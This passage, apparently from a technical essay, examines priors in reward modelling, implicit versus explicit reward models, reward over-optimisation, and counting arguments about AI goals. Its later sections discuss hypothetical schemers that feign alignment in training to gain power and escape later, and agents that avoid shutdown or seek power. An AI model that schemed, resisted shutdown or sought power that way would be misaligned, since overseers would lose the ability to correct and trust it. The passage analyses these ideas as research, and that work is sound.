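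The estimates also depend on the weights' starting values. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that improves the fit fastest. In the two-layer network without a penalty, the slope changes at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$. Suppose the network has a second such pair of weights for the hotel's location, and that both weights for rating start at 0.1 while both weights for location start at 0.3. The same evidence then changes the slope for location nine times as fast as the slope for rating at first. If the person's choices are unanimous, the likelihood keeps rising as the slopes grow, so the estimates also depend on when the programmer stops training.

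### Looking for the most probable function

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that one can reparametrise any model so that any chosen setting of its weights maximises the posterior. They therefore study the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Converting a density over weights into a density over functions brings in a Jacobian factor, and the quantity to maximise becomes

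$$\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det E_{x}\big[J_\theta(x)^{\top}J_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $J_\theta(x)$ is the derivative of the network's output for input $x$ with respect to the weights, and the average is over a chosen distribution of inputs. The last term, like Cerquides's correction to the MAP estimate, divides the posterior density by a volume that changes with the coordinates in the same way as the density does.

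In one example, the coefficients have the form $e^\theta$, where $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data, the most probable $\theta$ is 0, which gives a coefficient of 1, but the most probable function has a coefficient of $e^{-1.44}$, or about 0.24.

The result no longer depends on how the programmer stores the weights, but it does depend on the distribution of inputs. Qiu and colleagues show that choosing this distribution is equivalent to choosing a measure of distance between functions. For example, each candidate discount factor $g$ defines a function that gives a reward delayed by $t$ years the worth $g^t$. A programmer who spreads probability evenly over these functions, and measures the distance between them only at a delay of $t$ years, gets a prior that is flat in $g^t$. With $g$ between 0 and 0.99, the probability of a horizon above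 50 years is 0.01 for a delay of one year, 0.10 for ten years and 0.40 for fifty. Someone who knows what the reward model is for can more easily discuss which inputs matter than how to store the weights.

The most probable function can also be a bad estimate. In the hotel example with two weights, the density of the slope is infinite at zero, so the most probable function gives every hotel the same reward after any finite number of choices. Qiu and colleagues show that neural networks also have trivial solutions with infinite posterior density. They add that a learner needs the posterior mean to maximise expected reward, and that the most probable function is not necessarily closer to this mean than the function given by the most probable weights.

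On a regression problem with a known true prior, their method found functions that predicted new data better and overfitted less. For large networks, the determinant can take orders of magnitude more computation and memory, so they used an approximation. This approximation was often no more accurate than ordinary training, but it tended to give better calibrated probabilities.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

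A language model processes a text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It computes these probabilities from a *hidden representation*, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Developers can turn such a model into a reward model in two ways.

An *explicit reward model* adds one new layer, which computes the reward as $u\cdot h_{x,y}$. Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation after a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and $u$ is a list of trainable weights.

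An *implicit reward model* needs no new layer. The formula for its reward comes from the usual objective for training a language model $\pi$ on human feedback, which is the expected reward minus a constant $\kappa$ times the model's divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before this training. (The literature writes $\beta$ for this constant, which here already stands for a person's consistency.) The best possible model is

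$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann model with the reference model as its reference measure. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\kappa\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\kappa\ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. *Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore puts the scaled log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons.

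If training doubles one response's probability and halves another's, the gap between their rewards is $\kappa\ln4$. The predicted probability that people prefer the first response is then 80% when $\kappa=1$ and 50.3% when $\kappa=0.01$. So $\kappa$ determines how far the language model must change to represent a given strength of preference.

### Exact maximum likelihood ignores labels

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting an explicit reward model and then optimising a language model for it gives the same result as fitting the language model directly, provided that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Their basic version leaves out the reference model and adds a bonus for randomness. A second version includes the reference model and assumes that the best language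 model is among those available.

The likelihood of a reward function does not depend on how the function is parametrised. If a person chose tea in seven comparisons out of ten, the likelihood peaks at a probability of 0.7, or equivalently at a reward gap of $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. Switching between probabilities and reward gaps does not move this peak, though it can move the peak of a posterior density, which is multiplied by a Jacobian factor. Any difference between explicit and implicit reward models must therefore come from the set of functions they can represent, from a penalty, or from training that does not find a unique optimum.

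The derivation of the implicit reward works for every reward function, so a language model of unlimited capacity could represent any preferences. A real network has a fixed size, so explicit and implicit reward models built on it may represent different sets of functions. Large networks can also fit nearly all of their training comparisons in many different ways. Equally good fits have the same likelihood, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

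Explicit and implicit reward models differ in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained both on human comparisons of summaries, starting from the same language model. The explicit model was the most accurate on new comparisons, followed by an implicit model without the reference term and then one with it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones.

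### How one comparison changes other rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated the cause. They trained pairs of explicit and implicit models from the same language model, with the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, so the models in each pair differed only in how they computed the reward. In their main experiments, both kinds ranked over 99% of the training comparisons correctly.

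Their theory follows a single step of gradient descent. Suppose a person prefers response $y^+$ to $y^-$ for a prompt $x$, and consider the effect on another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If training leaves the hidden representations fixed, the explicit reward changes by

$$\eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the current reward model gives to the wrong choice. The reward of the new response rises if its representation is more aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. The words themselves matter only through the representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

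For the implicit model, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is a product of hidden representations multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. For tokens from the preferred response, a positive coefficient passes the increase in reward on to the new response. The coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative if they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. Training that raises the reward of "yes" can lower the reward of "certainly", because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other.

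Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for responses of one token, again with fixed representations. An implicit model trained by gradient descent is exactly 50% accurate when it compares two tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Each token has its own weights, and training never changes those of unseen tokens, so the difference between their rewards stays at zero. An explicit model trained for long enough correctly ranks every pair that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the direction in representation space that separates the preferred training responses from the rejected ones by the widest margin.

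In this simple case we can write down the built-in priors. Give every trainable weight an independent Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$, centred on its starting value. If the explicit model's new layer starts at zero, each reward function is a Gaussian process, with these covariances between the rewards of two responses:

| Model | Covariance between the reward of $y$ to $x$ and the reward of $y'$ to $x'$ |
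|---|---|
| Explicit | $s^2\,h_{x,y}\cdot h_{x',y'}$ |
| Implicit, ignoring terms that depend only on the prompt | $\kappa^2s^2\,h_x\cdot h_{x'}$ if $y=y'$, otherwise 0 |

The implicit model treats different words as unrelated, much as Ramachandran and Amir's independent priors treated the rewards of different states. The explicit model also makes a substantive assumption, that texts with similar representations deserve similar rewards, and this assumption is no more reliable than the representations themselves.

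### Changed wording and changed subject

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. They wrote four answers of each type for training, then tested the models on paraphrases. Averaged over four language models and three random seeds, both kinds of reward model were 100% accurate on the original answers. On the paraphrases, accuracy stayed at 100% for the explicit models but fell to about 2% for the implicit ones.

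An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models almost completely reversed the preference, which fits the theory's negative coefficients. The choice of phrases may have contributed, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", which began only disagreeing answers in training. This would still be reliance on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy closer to 50%.

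The larger experiments used three random seeds and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons of general chat responses, and another from 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions in RewardMATH. RewardBench is a separate collection of tests for reward models. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
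|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, new examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
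| RewardMATH | Chat, new examples | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat, paraphrased | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| RewardMATH | Chat, translated into French | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat, translated into Spanish | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording, but do as well or better when the subject changes. The contrast is clearest on the mathematics section of RewardBench, where the implicit models led by 22 points after training on chat, but the explicit models led by 47 after training on other mathematical solutions. Neither built-in prior is better in general, and Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit one sometimes does better on new subjects.

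The chat results support the proposed mechanism less clearly than the controlled test does. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by about 7 points, so the explicit models' lead of nearly 11 points was already there on new examples with ordinary wording. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 11 points and the implicit models' by only 3. Paraphrasing removed 46% of the implicit models' accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing and 26% of the explicit models', while translation removed 21% and 42%. Razin and colleagues explain the original lead by noting that new chat examples also express familiar kinds of content in different words. This is plausible, but it blurs the distinction between ordinary and changed wording. Each test set had only 200 examples, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect which examples were sampled.

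### Rival explanations

Razin and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gap. The first is that an implicit model must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. They proved that an implicit model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\kappa}$. With $\kappa=0.01$ and a margin of 0.01, this factor is about 2.7, so a model that almost never produces a correct response can still recognise one.

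They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit models recognised valid routes in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. When asked to produce a route for each network, they never produced a valid one.

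The second explanation is that implicit rewards depend on the hidden representations at every token, some of which may be misleading, while an explicit reward uses only the last one. The third is that the reference term is responsible. An explicit model that averaged all the representations and an implicit model without the reference term behaved much like the standard versions, though Razin and colleagues tested this with only one language model. They also trained a third kind of reward model, whose reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. It generalised much like the explicit models, with 66.6% accuracy on the reworded chat examples.

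Swamy and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation. They suggest that reward functions are often simpler than the language models that maximise them, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training an explicit reward model first would then restrict the search to language models that are optimal for some simple reward. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model. Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why language models trained in two stages perform better, but deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy. Their experiment with Hamiltonian cycles supports them on that point, though it covers only one artificial task.

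Swamy and colleagues found that adding the reference term reduces accuracy further, which is compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding that removing it doesn't close the gap. Both disputed explanations are also claims about built-in priors. Under one, training favours simple functions of the network's output, and under the other, it favours functions tied to particular tokens.

### Values inherited from the base model

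Explicit reward models depend heavily on hidden representations, which come from the language model they are built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of language model affects the values that reward models express. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models, score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

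These models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, using the same comparisons and settings for both base models. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. On a second dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. In a further test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

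Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have made the starting values harder to overcome. Christian and colleagues note that confirming this would require a more targeted experiment.

They also traced the difference to the base models. By the formula for implicit rewards, any two language models define a reward function that would train the first into the second. Raw log-ratios of the two models' probabilities give extreme scores to words that neither model would use, so they weighted each ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. For the reward that would turn the smallest Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

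The starting weights behave like a prior that comparisons gradually outweigh. Christian and colleagues tested only a few dimensions of value, and scoring one-word answers is an unusual use of a reward model. The gaps may persist because few comparisons in the training data bear on whether freedom is better than love. If so, the total number of comparisons would be a poor measure of how much evidence is needed to outweigh the prior.

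### Bayesian reward models and ensembles

Developers cannot tell from a single reward model's score for a text whether that score comes mostly from the model's built-in prior. This is dangerous when they optimise a language model against the reward model, because optimisation favours texts with mistakenly high scores. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

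*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) adds uncertainty estimates to a reward model after ordinary training. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. This gives each response a distribution over rewards, and the method lowers the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this penalty reduces over-optimisation when a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The 2026 paper proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few examples given with the prompt.

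The Laplace approximation depends on coordinates because it fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior density, and the location of that peak depends on the coordinates. In the earlier example, where the person chose tea three times out of three, the exact posterior probability that they prefer tea is 0.94. The approximation gives 0.89 when the coordinate is the reward gap. It does not apply when the coordinate is $q$, because the peak is then at the edge of the range.

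An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting values or training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining the members' scores: their mean, their minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for the human judge. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the penalised mean prevented over-optimisation. The plain mean did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for divergence from the reference model eliminated it.

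Full ensembles need a lot of computing resources, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three parallel final layers. During reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The network with three final layers largely avoided this decline and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

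These results show that caution about uncertain rewards helps, but the uncertainty still depends on choices made before training. If an explicit reward model has fixed hidden representations, gradient descent never changes its reward gap between two responses whose difference in representation is orthogonal to every such difference in the training data. The spread of this gap across an ensemble therefore depends only on the members' initial weights. If all the weights start at zero, the spread is zero, even though none of the models has learned the gap from the data. With a Gaussian prior and the Laplace approximation, doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles the posterior standard deviation of this gap.

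Taking the minimum also requires the members to share a zero point. Adding a constant to all of one member's rewards doesn't change how it compares responses, but a large negative constant makes that member's score the minimum for every response.

The tests against gold models also miss errors that the gold model shares with the reward model being tested. In the 2024 experiments, both models came from the same family of language models, so a preference inherited from that family would have counted as correct. An ensemble built on a single base model has a similar limitation, since all its members start from the same representations. Combining reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen would at least expose the differences that Christian and colleagues found.

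## Arguments from the number of possible goals

Some researchers use a prior over value functions to represent their own beliefs about which goals an AI system will have after training. A common way to predict these goals is to compare the number of possible goals of each kind.

### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced systems will pretend to share their developers' aims. He calls a system a *schemer* if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

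Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. It might collect them because it wants coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with coins, or because it wants reward for its own sake. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer could instead want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and collect coins only because poor performance might lead the developers to change its goals. More of the possible goals that lead to good performance in training therefore belong to schemers than to non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument assumes that the system has goals, that it understands how it is being trained, and that doing well in training is a good way to gain power.

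Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite, so "more" requires a measure rather than a count. He adds that a real computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's weights, which would allow a literal count. But that count depends on how computers space the numbers they store. In the standard 32-bit format, about half of the positive numbers lie below 1, and the rest are spread up to about $3\times10^{38}$. If every setting counts equally, each weight has a 37% chance of exceeding ten billion in magnitude. The literal count therefore describes a distribution that nobody uses, since no developer starts training from such weights.

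Inferring "more likely" from "more" also requires training to be about equally likely to select any of the systems counted. Carlsmith calls the argument that makes this inference directly the *strict counting argument*, and does not rely on it. He compares the problem to predicting where Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may have a favourite cuisine, it is tempting to spread probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that could do well in training, including schemers. The probability of a schemer is 1/4 if each kind gets equal weight, 1/2 if schemers and non-schemers get equal weight, and close to 1 if each goal gets equal weight.

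He is moved instead by what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer that does well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training will avoid it. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether he finds it persuasive only because people around him take scheming seriously. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than humans and trained by standard methods. He did not calculate this figure from a count, and it also reflects reasons to doubt that scheming will arise, such as the extra reasoning that schemers have to do.

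### How much selection can overcome a count

A counting argument can go wrong by ignoring the power of selection. Carlsmith's example is that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. If there were $2^{100}$ schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of goals that remain, a hundred steps would be enough to cancel the imbalance. He cites an informal estimate that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

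But the hundred steps have to favour non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically in training, the evidence cannot change their relative probabilities, as with the traveller's late trains. Selection against schemers therefore requires some difference between them. One possible difference is the effort a schemer spends working out why it should behave well and looking for chances to escape. Another may arise before the system understands its situation, when goals that lead it away from the coins still reduce its reward.

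Both of these are facts about training, and neither depends on how many schemer goals there are. If a schemer's extra reasoning slows it down enough to lose reward, it loses the same reward whether it wants paperclips or staples.

### The parallel with overfitting

In 2024, critics of the counting argument replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. A network that *overfits* matches its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can do almost anything on inputs outside the training examples, while only a few functions continue the pattern in them.

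They illustrated this with the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. If a network trains on 992 problems, the number of functions that get all 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

If all of these functions are equally probable, the chance of a correct answer to any new problem is 1 in 19,999. Yet when Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 such problems in 2022, it learned to solve new ones. Networks can also represent the bad functions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples and fail elsewhere, and found that these networks were close to the ones ordinary training produces.

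This rules out a uniform prior over functions, which would prevent any learning, just as giving equal weight to every sequence of draws does in Rathmanner and Hutter's urn example.

Defenders of counting reply that one should count programs or settings of weights instead of functions. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long, and a program for the correct pattern needs only the first 8. The other 12 bits can take any values, so 4,096 programs compute the correct pattern. Suppose also that 1,000 overfitting functions fit the examples, and each needs all 20 bits. The overfitting functions outnumber the correct one by 1,000 to 1, but a program drawn at random from those that fit the examples has an 80% chance of computing the correct pattern. As the strings of bits get longer, the same count leads to the universal prior.

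If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, so the overfitting example doesn't refute this kind of counting. But it no longer shows that schemers are common, because the original argument gave only the number of possible goals, which does not determine how much of the space of weights schemers occupy. Carlsmith considers whether schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be simpler. He guesses that the burden of their extra reasoning outweighs this advantage, because any capable system must represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway. A schemer is then simpler only in which concept it uses as its goal.

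Many of those who disagree with the critics accept that the relevant measure is the one that training induces, which combines the distribution of starting weights with the effects of the data and the training procedure. Carlsmith mentions research by Mingard and colleagues that suggests the starting distribution already favours simple functions. But researchers cannot yet calculate how much probability this measure gives to schemers, and the experiments on reward models described earlier show that it is hard to predict even which of two architectures will generalise better.

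The comparison with overfitting weakens Carlsmith's hazy argument less than the strict one. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and also 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Last week Bob played golf. Counting venues would have wrongly made the cinema the best guess, but it is still reasonable to think that he may well have gone to a Chinese restaurant. The failure of one count is evidence about another only if the same preference explains both choices.

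Comparing scheming to overfitting requires asking whether whatever leads networks to generalise also works against schemers. A schemer doesn't obviously fail to generalise, because it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, and only its circumstances change. Critics suggest that training favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must behave very differently once it notices a chance to escape. If this holds for advanced systems, it would be direct evidence against scheming and would matter more than any count of possible goals.

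### Goals or behaviour

The critics also cite the paradoxes of indifference, including Bertrand's, to reject equal weighting in general. Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to explanatory variables, which could rescue the strict argument if a system's goal explains its behaviour. For example, a system might have a separate component that stores its goal and a general planner that pursues whatever is stored there. The observer would then spread probability over the possible contents of this component, and the parallel with overfitting would fail because input–output functions would not be the explanatory variable.

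The critics doubt that training produces planners that can serve any goal. Such a planner has to retain information that is useless for its present goal, so it is usually more efficient to train a whole network for its task. They hold that a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, and that there is nothing further to count.

Human behaviour suggests that this goes too far. Someone who books a flight because they want to visit New York has represented that goal and worked out how to achieve it, and the goal explains the booking. But this supports only the claim that goals can explain behaviour. To apply Huemer's rule, the observer would also need to know what explains the goals, and for a trained system the obvious answer is its training.

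### Counting the measures

Another defence is that almost any measure gives very little weight to goals friendly to human beings, unless someone has built specific information about human beings into the measure. For example, of all the possible settings of an enormous network's parameters, a few would make it superintelligent, and only a tiny share of those would make it friendly.

A reply in a recent online discussion of counting arguments was that appealing to "almost any measure" counts measures instead of goals. The phrase has no meaning without a measure over measures, and choosing one starts the regress that Shackel described for chords. In a biological parallel, perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs because legs were useful.

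The defence has some force against someone who refuses to use any measure. Nearly everyone would agree that a superintelligent system is unlikely to devote itself to drawing cartoon cats, but it is hard to explain why without a measure. Defenders add that people reveal probabilities by their bets. Suppose someone accepts a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, and that they would live to collect. They must then assign some probability to survival. But if they care only about expected money, accepting the bet commits them only to a probability above one in a hundred billion, which both sides of the dispute could accept.

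The claim about almost any measure is most plausible for untrained systems. Developers put specific information about human beings into training, through human writing and human judgements. Friendly goals have low weight before training, so this information must raise their weight a great deal to make them likely, and the claim does not settle whether it does.

### Rearranging rewards

Some mathematical results do not depend on choosing one prior over goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, starts from any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. The set of these rearrangements is the *orbit* of the reward function.

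Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which is permanent, or enter a corridor that leads to a library and a garden. It can stay in either room for ever, and it is patient enough that only its final state matters. The three possible final states have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent should avoid it in the other four.

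The share is the same for any three different numbers, so nobody has to choose a scale for rewards. The probability of avoiding shutdown is therefore 2/3 under every continuous prior that is symmetric across the three states, whether it is uniform, Gaussian or U-shaped.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-g}{g}\,E\big[V^*(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the expected return of the best policy from $s$, $g$ is the discount factor and the average runs over the observer's distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $g$ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

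*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates the main theorems. One state offers at least as many options as another if some pairs of states can be swapped so that the agent could do everything from the first that it could do from the second. The first state then has at least as much power under most rearrangements of any distribution over finitely many reward functions. A further theorem is that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal, provided the agent cannot reach either set by another action. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second.

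This is a weak sense of "most", since a tie satisfies it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, strengthens the result for a small environment, where avoiding shutdown gives the best average reward in at least three-quarters of every orbit. The paper also suggests that this share may grow with the number of alternatives. Perhaps only one in a million reward functions over the states of the game Pac-Man would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

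The theorems still depend on how the observer divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. With ten dreams, a library and a garden, there are twelve final states, and the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of them:

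| Final states | Share of arrangements in which the agent gives up the library and the garden |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state, library, garden | 1/3 |
| Ten dreams with separate rewards, library, garden | 5/6 |
| Ten dreams that always share one reward, library, garden | 1/3 |

If the second row described real agents, developers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. If an intelligent agent would value all the dreams about equally, as in the third row, the number of states no longer determines the answer. Thorstad sympathises with this response, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown seem unattractive.

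He also argues that rearrangements give little evidence about which goals an agent could easily have had. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 arrangements of these values, a crime has the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list raises that share but doesn't make an ordinary upbringing more likely to produce a criminal. Similarly, the theorems contain no model of how training gives an agent its goals. Turner has since described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

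The theorems establish what optimal behaviour looks like for a wide range of goals in the environments they cover, which a defender could say was their purpose. But avoiding shutdown is far less than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad observes that power in their sense is only a good position for achieving one's goals, and that an agent that wants to benefit people would seek it too.

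### Drawing desires at random

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim by drawing an agent's desires at random. He grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, we should think of a superintelligent system's desires as drawn this way. He sets aside the possibility that training a system for a task makes it more likely to desire to perform that task.

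A desire function assigns a number to each possible world. Gallow assumes that the numbers for different worlds are independent and have continuous distributions, each symmetric around the same mean. He calls an act convergent if an agent with $n$ options has a greater than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. This is a weak standard, because an act with a 15% chance would meet it when there are ten options.

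Under these assumptions, each of two acts is equally likely to be the better one in a single decision. The difference between their expected values is a sum of independent, symmetric quantities, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. If one act leads to survival and the other to destruction, the chance of choosing survival is 1/2.

Biases can appear when there are more than two acts. Suppose one act leads to a known world, two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds, and all nine worlds are different. If the values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the first act also has a standard deviation of 1. For each of the others it is 1/2, because high and low values partly cancel in the average. The first act is best with probability 0.40, and each of the others with probability 0.30. The first act is also worst with probability 0.40, because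 its value is more often extreme in either direction. Gallow proves more generally that, with Gaussian desires, an act becomes more likely to be chosen as it leaves less to chance, as measured by the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, in line with Bostrom's view, and a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. For example, if the agent at the corridor plans ahead, it has three plans, and two of them begin by avoiding shutdown. But having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering people could remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that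 catastrophe is the default outcome.

This result depends largely on the independence assumption, which also mattered when Ramachandran and Amir gave every state its own reward. Most agents would probably assign similar values to worlds that differ only in trivial ways. If the four possible results of an uncertain act were always equal in value, averaging them would not reduce the spread. Each of the three acts would then be best with probability 1/3, and the bias towards leaving less to chance would disappear in this example.

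Gallow considers his probability distribution over desires very natural, but knows of no natural distribution over the decisions an agent might face. Some of his results hold in every decision, and the others require an assumption about which decisions are likely. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or resist it, and each available act has one certain and distinct result. If hiding is the only way to resist, the agent resists with probability 1/2. If it can also copy itself to another computer, the probability is 2/3.
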